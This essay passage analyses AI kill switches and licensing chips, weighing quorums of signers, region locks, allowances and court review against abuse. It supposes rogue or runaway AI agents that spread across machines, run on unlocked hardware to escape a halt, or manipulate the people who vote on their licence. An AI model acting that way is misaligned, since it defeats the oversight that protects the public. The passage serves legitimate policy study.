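Some people think an emergency off switch may be necessary but that whoever holds it will be tempted to misuse it. They want limits that make misuse difficult, built into the chip where possible and written into law where not. Most of these limits also make the switch slower, weaker or easier to evade. American lawmakers have not settled the basic questions. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) call it "dangerously unclear" who would use an AI kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified.

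### Buterin's soft pause

In January 2025 Vitalik Buterin proposed a halt that nobody could use against a single owner. He described it in *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025), an essay on speeding up technologies that help people defend themselves without concentrating power. He would prefer to make people legally liable for the harm their AI does, and would support this "soft pause" only if liability were not enough.

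Makers of industrial-scale AI hardware would add a trusted chip that lets the hardware run only if it receives three signatures every week, one from each of three major international bodies. At least one of these bodies would have no military ties. If any of the three withheld its signature, the hardware would stop. The aim is to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one to two years if a nearly superintelligent AI began to act in ways that risked catastrophe. Buterin thinks a year of emergency preparation at that point could be worth a hundred years of complacent work.

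The signatures would be the same for every device, like a weekly password printed in every newspaper. The three bodies could not license one machine without licensing all the others, and they would not need to know who owned any of them. This prevents selective persecution, because a government that wanted to silence a tenants' association by halting its server would also have to halt data centres all over the world, including its own. Buterin also worries that safety laws usually exempt the armed forces, which he considers the most likely source of a disaster with superintelligent AI. He thinks exceptions to a hardware lock would be harder to make, and that random inspections could check for them.

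For the same reason, the soft pause cannot stop one rogue agent. If a criminal ran an agent on a server with eight accelerators, the three bodies could stop it only by stopping nearly all the industrial AI hardware in the world. They would be very unlikely to do that over a series of bank thefts. If the criminal ran the agent on a gaming card, the pause would not affect it, because Buterin's proposal leaves out consumer hardware. Buterin wants to avoid "spy chips or kill switches in consumer laptops", and he expects the nuisance of going online every week to discourage anyone from extending the scheme to them.

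Even a successful pause would leave many agents running. Epoch AI estimates that AI computing capacity at the end of 2025 was equivalent to 20 million H100s. A 99% cut would leave the equivalent of 200,000, each able to run a 27-billion-parameter model. That would be acceptable for Buterin's purpose of giving people a better chance in a fast contest with a runaway superintelligence. He calls the pause a temporary stopgap because laptops are probably about five years behind supercomputers. For running models, the benchmark results described earlier suggest that consumer hardware may catch up in about a year.

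The design also needs a reliable clock, because a signature that works on every device cannot use the random numbers that prevent reuse in Petrie's off-switch. If a chip without a clock accepted each week's signature once, an owner could leave it unused for a year and then, once a pause began, run it for a year on the 52 signatures published in the meantime.

### Stopping one owner or everyone

A halt that can stop one criminal can also be used against one dissident, because a chip cannot detect why the issuer has refused it a licence. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) suggests that officials look for the least disruptive action that will end an incident, because broader ones do more collateral damage. That is good advice for an honest official, and it favours a targeted halt. But collateral damage also discourages a dishonest official from using an all-or-nothing halt,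 so a more precise switch removes some of the protection against abuse.

The separate signing keys that Petrie suggests for different batches of chips could also let an issuer stop one batch at a time. If a billion devices were divided at random into 1,000 groups, halting one agent would stop a million devices, so a government could not quietly use the switch to persecute a journalist. However, ten rogue agents would probably be in ten different groups, so stopping them would shut down about 10 million devices. Investigators would still have to trace each agent to its group. Smaller groups would make the halt more useful because fewer other devices would stop, but they would also make abuse easier to hide.

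A halt could also cover an area. Aarne and Petrie describe a region lock, in which a chip runs only if it gets a quick enough reply from an approved server nearby. Whoever controlled the servers could shut down all of these chips in an area, but could not single one out if the chips sent nothing that identified them. This might help against an agent that investigators had traced to a city but not to a building. It would also let a government shut down the computers in a city where people were protesting.

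Whichever version they chose, designers might want to prevent a later government from changing it. Aarne and Petrie discuss a "ratchet", under which the rules in a chip can only become more permissive. Optional updates are one way to do this, since owners would install only the ones that gave them more freedom. An issuer could then never add a targeted halt to chips sold with an all-or-nothing one. But it also couldn't repair a flaw that let owners escape the halt, or restrict something found to be dangerous after the chips were sold.

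### How many signers to require

Launching a nuclear missile usually takes at least two officers, so that one cannot do it alone. If chips need a signed licence renewal to keep running, a similar rule makes a halt easier, because the chips stop whenever too few people sign.

Suppose five bodies share the power to sign, and each independently has a 10% chance of being captured by somebody who wants to abuse the switch. If three signatures are enough to renew a licence, the chips stop only if at least three captured signers refuse. The chance that at least three are captured is 10 × 0.1<sup>3</sup> × 0.9<sup>2</sup> + 5 × 0.1<sup>4</sup> × 0.9 + 0.1<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.9%. If renewal requires all five signatures, any one captured signer can stop the chips, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 41%.

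The table compares all five possible rules. For a real emergency, it assumes that all five signers are honest and that each has an 80% chance of recognising the danger and refusing in time. The last column gives the chance that enough signers are captured to keep a rogue agent's chip running when the others want to stop it. All the probabilities are invented.

| Signatures needed to renew | Refusals needed to halt | Captured signers can force a halt | Honest signers halt in an emergency | Captured signers can keep a rogue chip running |
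|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 0.001% | 33% | 41% |
| 2 of 5 | 4 | 0.05% | 74% | 8% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 0.9% | 94% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 8% | 99% | 0.05% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 41% | 99.97% | 0.001% |

The three-of-five rule does well in every column. It does better than a single issuer with the same weaknesses, which would have a 10% chance of being captured and an 80% chance of acting in an emergency. So a quorum need not weaken the backstop, although five bodies may take longer than one to decide.

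This calculation is weakest in assuming that each signer would be captured independently of the others. American sanctions on the International Criminal Court led several companies to drop the same people because each company feared the same punishment. An extra 2% chance of something capturing all five signers at once would raise the chance of a forced halt under the three-of-five rule from 0.9% to 2.8%. Choosing signers from rival countries would make simultaneous capture less likely, but rivals might also disagree about whether there was an emergency.

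Buterin's rule requires all three bodies to sign, so any one of them can stop all the chips by refusing. If each body has an independent 10% chance of being captured, there is a 27% chance that at least one will be. A captured body could blackmail everyone, though it couldn't single out anyone to persecute. Aarne and Petrie describe an especially dangerous case, in which a state bypasses the lock on its own chips and then refuses to sign for anyone else's.

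To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie propose requiring every major state to approve new rules but letting a smaller number, such as a majority, extend the existing ones. A state could then block a change it disliked without shutting down the world's chips. If one signature were enough for an extension, though, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules and secretly keep the old ones in force in its own data centres. If an extension took two of only three signers, any two could act together against the third. The number needed for an extension matters most for an emergency halt, because the signers stop the chips by refusing to extend the chips' licences.

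*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests using several signatures to approve the start of frontier training runs. This seems easier than using them to license agents, because a laboratory can plan a large training run well in advance and wait a week for an answer, while a billion devices would constantly need their licenses renewed.

### Several issuers, or a vote

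Aarne and Petrie also propose letting several major states issue licences, with a licence from any one of them being sufficient. A chip would then stop only if every issuer refused it, as in the first row of the table. This gives dissidents strong protection, because someone one government wanted to punish could get a licence from another. A judge under American sanctions, for example, might use a European issuer.

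A criminal could do the same. With five issuers, there is a 41% chance that at least one has been captured and would license a rogue agent. An owner whose government protects him would not have to look abroad. This arrangement is therefore weakest when the machine is in a country that won't help, which is also when a chip-level halt would add most to ordinary policing.

The signers don't have to be states. *Resourced Authority* proposes letting the people whom an agent affects decide whether to renew its licence. In each period, they can spend credits from a limited budget to support or oppose renewal. To score each side, the system adds up the square roots of the contributions and squares the total, which gives more weight to the number of people than to how much each one spends. If five supporters each spend four credits, their side scores (5 × 2)<sup>2</sup>, or 100. One opponent who spends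 36 credits scores 36, so the agent keeps running even though the opponent spent more than all the supporters combined.

This would make it harder for a rich company or a small group of officials to control the decision. But the paper excludes catastrophic and irreversible harm, which is the main reason to have an emergency switch. It also leaves open how to prevent an agent from manipulating the people who vote on it.

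### A bill of rights for computation

Quorums and votes still let the issuer take away all of an owner's computing power. A baseline allowance limits how much the issuer can take. Petrie and colleagues compare it to a bill of rights because it keeps some computation possible whatever the issuer wants.

The simplest version slows the chip down instead of stopping it. Petrie and Aarne suggest a minimal mode that nobody can revoke, with limited performance. Suppose an agent needs 200,000 tokens a day to handle a household's mail and bills. That is about 3% of what the gaming PC described earlier can produce, so the household could manage on a small allowance. A hacking job of a million tokens would take five days at that rate, although a criminal could finish sooner by using more machines.

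A slowdown also makes mistakes less harmful. *Piros gombot akarnak az AI-hoz, Amerikában már törvénybe is foglalnák* (Világgazdaság, 2026) describes Lieu's bill as a series of steps in which officials could slow a dangerous AI, restrict its access and finally stop it. But officials may use a gentle first step more readily. An official who would not dare shut down a tenants' association might slow its agents during the week of a court hearing, which could be enough to make the association lose.

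An allowance could also cover particular models instead of a particular amount of work. Authorities would sign a model as safe, together with its required safeguards, and chips would always be allowed to run it. Petrie and colleagues point out that most people who only use models might then never need a licence. Owners would apply for one only to do something else, such as develop a new model.

This would protect ordinary users well, but it has three drawbacks. Authorities could not withdraw approval from a model, even though people may discover how dangerous it is only long after its release. An approved model could still be manipulated by a malicious email, unless the required safeguards prevented that. Owners who adapted a model to their own work, one of the main reasons for running it at home, would presumably need approval for the new version.

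Deciding how large the allowance should be is also hard. Models keep getting more efficient, so an amount of computation that is harmless today may be dangerous in a few years. Al Ramiah and colleagues want regulators to be able to revise their limits on training quickly, and cite European rules that allow this without a vote of the full parliament. That makes sense for a safety limit, but an allowance that officials can reduce whenever they like is not much of a guarantee. If they can't reduce it, though, they can't correct a mistake in it, which is why Petrie and colleagues consider permanent baseline rules technically very challenging.

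The difficulty of enforcement is a reason to make the allowance generous. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a review of ways to enforce international AI agreements, finds that tracking new chips can in principle work at any size threshold, but that finding hidden computing capacity becomes the main obstacle as the threshold falls. A small allowance would therefore restrict many machines that the authorities had little chance of finding.

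The most complete guarantee is to leave the override out of people's own devices. Aarne and Petrie recommend putting enforcement features only in specialised AI chips, not in personal communication devices, and Buterin would similarly exempt consumer hardware. Most households would then have nothing to fear from the issuer, but the switch could not stop an agent on a home computer.

### Public records

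Secrecy would make many abuses easier. For example, the signers might announce a pause but secretly sign for a favoured company's data centre. Buterin suggests that chips could require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public record with so many copies that nobody can quietly change it. Because his signatures work on every device, publishing one would restart everybody's hardware, so the signers couldn't secretly exempt one company.

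Web browsers already use a similar check. Since 2018, Chrome has accepted new website certificates only if their issuers have recorded them in public logs, which makes forged certificates much easier to notice.

A log of signatures is less useful against a targeted halt, because the issuer abuses its power by not signing. Petrie and colleagues note that a licence proves somebody issued it, but that it is harder to prove nobody issued one. Owners could post their requests to the log, so that everyone could see which went unanswered. If an issuer normally refused 20 chips a week and then refused 5,000 in the week before an election, journalists would want to know why. The requests would have to be anonymous, or the log would publicly list who owned powerful computers.

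Public records also have drawbacks in an emergency. If the chips needed proof from the log, a log failure would stop them all. A malicious owner who saw that the weekly signature was missing would also know that a halt had begun, and could have several days to finish an attack or move the agent to an older chip.

### Courts and expiry dates

The chip cannot check whether an emergency is real or whether officials have tried everything else, so the law has to set those limits. California's proposed power over AI companies, described earlier, is one model. Al Bayan's report on the plan, *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, says that a full shutdown would be a last resort and that an order would stay in force while courts heard a challenge. A similar law for chips could require the issuer to show a judge that the bank, the internet provider and the police had all failed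 or would be too late.

Keeping an order in force during a challenge prevents a dangerous company from using the courts to gain time, but it is harder on a household. OpenAI has lawyers who can file a challenge within hours, while a family whose computer has stopped may first have to find a lawyer, and they can't use the agent on that computer to help write the court papers.

A judge could instead review the refusal before it took effect. Weekly licences would often leave enough time for an urgent hearing, but six-hour licences would leave little unless a judge was on call. A faster switch would therefore usually mean a weaker review.

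A court order also works only if the issuer obeys it. One solution would be to give a court its own key, so that chips accepted a licence from either the issuer or the court. A judge who found that the issuer had unlawfully refused a licence could then restart the chip directly. This would protect owners better than an order the issuer might ignore, but it would give criminals a second key to steal and a second institution to deceive.

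The power could also end on a fixed date unless the legislature renewed it. This would force legislators to reconsider a switch that had proved useless or that officials had started to use for other purposes. But renewal can become routine. In the United States, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed the one that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 for more than 45 years.

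An expiry date built into the chip would be harder to extend. For example, the chip could stop requiring licences after eight years. If owners replaced a quarter of their machines each year, as in the earlier calculation, about 10% of machines would be more than eight years old and therefore unlocked, and a malicious owner would look for one of those. Hardware expiry would thus give owners a guarantee that no future government could revoke, but it would leave a permanent gap in coverage.

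### When the switch would be worth having

A calculation with illustrative numbers can show how good the restraints would have to be. Nobody has measured the real values. Suppose the chance of a disaster caused by a self-hosted agent is 1% a year, the other defences would fail half the time, and the halt would then work 30% of the time. The switch would avert, on average, 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.15%, of the disaster's harm each year.

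If there is a 0.5% chance each year that somebody seriously abuses the switch, the expected yearly harm from abuse is 0.5% of the harm one abuse would do. The switch is worth having only if this is less than 0.15% of the harm the disaster would do, so one abuse must do less than 30% as much harm as the disaster. For instance, if the disaster would kill a million people, the abuse must be less bad than 300,000 deaths.

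In general, the limit is the product of the yearly chance of disaster, the share of cases where other defences fail, and the halt's success rate, divided by the yearly chance of abuse. The table shows how the limit changes.

| Assumption changed | Disaster per year | Other defences fail | Halt works | Abuse per year | Abuse must cost less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 50% | 30% | 0.5% | 30% of the disaster |
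| Disasters are rarer | 0.1% | 50% | 30% | 0.5% | 3% |
| Other defences are better | 1% | 10% | 30% | 0.5% | 6% |
| The owner avoids locked chips | 1% | 50% | 4.5% | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| Abuse is likelier | 1% | 50% | 30% | 2% | 7.5% |
| Restraints work well | 1% | 50% | 20% | 0.1% | 100% |

The row about locked chips may be more realistic than the first. The success rate of about 30% is the earlier estimate for a machine chosen at random. But the cases in which every other defence has failed would mostly involve malicious owners or agents that had spread to many machines, and these are also the hardest for a halt to stop. The 4.5% is the earlier estimate for a malicious owner who looks for an unlocked chip, and it is also based partly on invented numbers.

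In the last row, the restraints make the halt a third less likely to work but cut the chance of abuse by four-fifths, which more than triples the limit. They are still worth adding only if an abuse would cost more than 12.5% as much as the disaster, because, compared with the first row, they reduce the yearly protection by 0.05% of the disaster's cost and the yearly chance of abuse by 0.4 percentage points. A quorum of independent signers is easier to justify, because the three-of-five rule in the earlier example made abuse less likely and an emergency halt more likely. An all-or-nothing rule removes almost all the protection if the switch is meant to stop single agents, because the signers would almost never use it for that, but the rule may be worth having if the switch is meant to slow a superintelligence.

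The calculation leaves out accidents and the cost of running the system. If these came to 0.05% of the disaster's cost each year, the net benefit would fall from 0.15% to 0.10%, and the limit in the first row would fall from 30% to 20%. The calculation also leaves out the damage done by using the halt correctly, which might be small for one refused chip but would be enormous for a pause that removed at least 90% of the world's computing power for a year or more.

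Other omitted considerations favour the switch. A halt might deter some attackers, and it might keep a frightened government from taking harsher emergency powers. The restraints could reduce the harm from each abuse as well as the chance of one. A dissident whose agent slowed down would lose much less than one whose computer stopped.

The kind of harm that abuse would do is the hardest thing to include. Survivors could rebuild after a disaster that killed a million people, but a government that used the switch to make itself permanent might harm many generations. If that harm were greater than the disaster's, the switch would fail the test in every row of the table. On Pettit's view of freedom, people lose some freedom as soon as anyone can halt their agents at will, so the switch would harm them every year even if the chance of abuse were zero.
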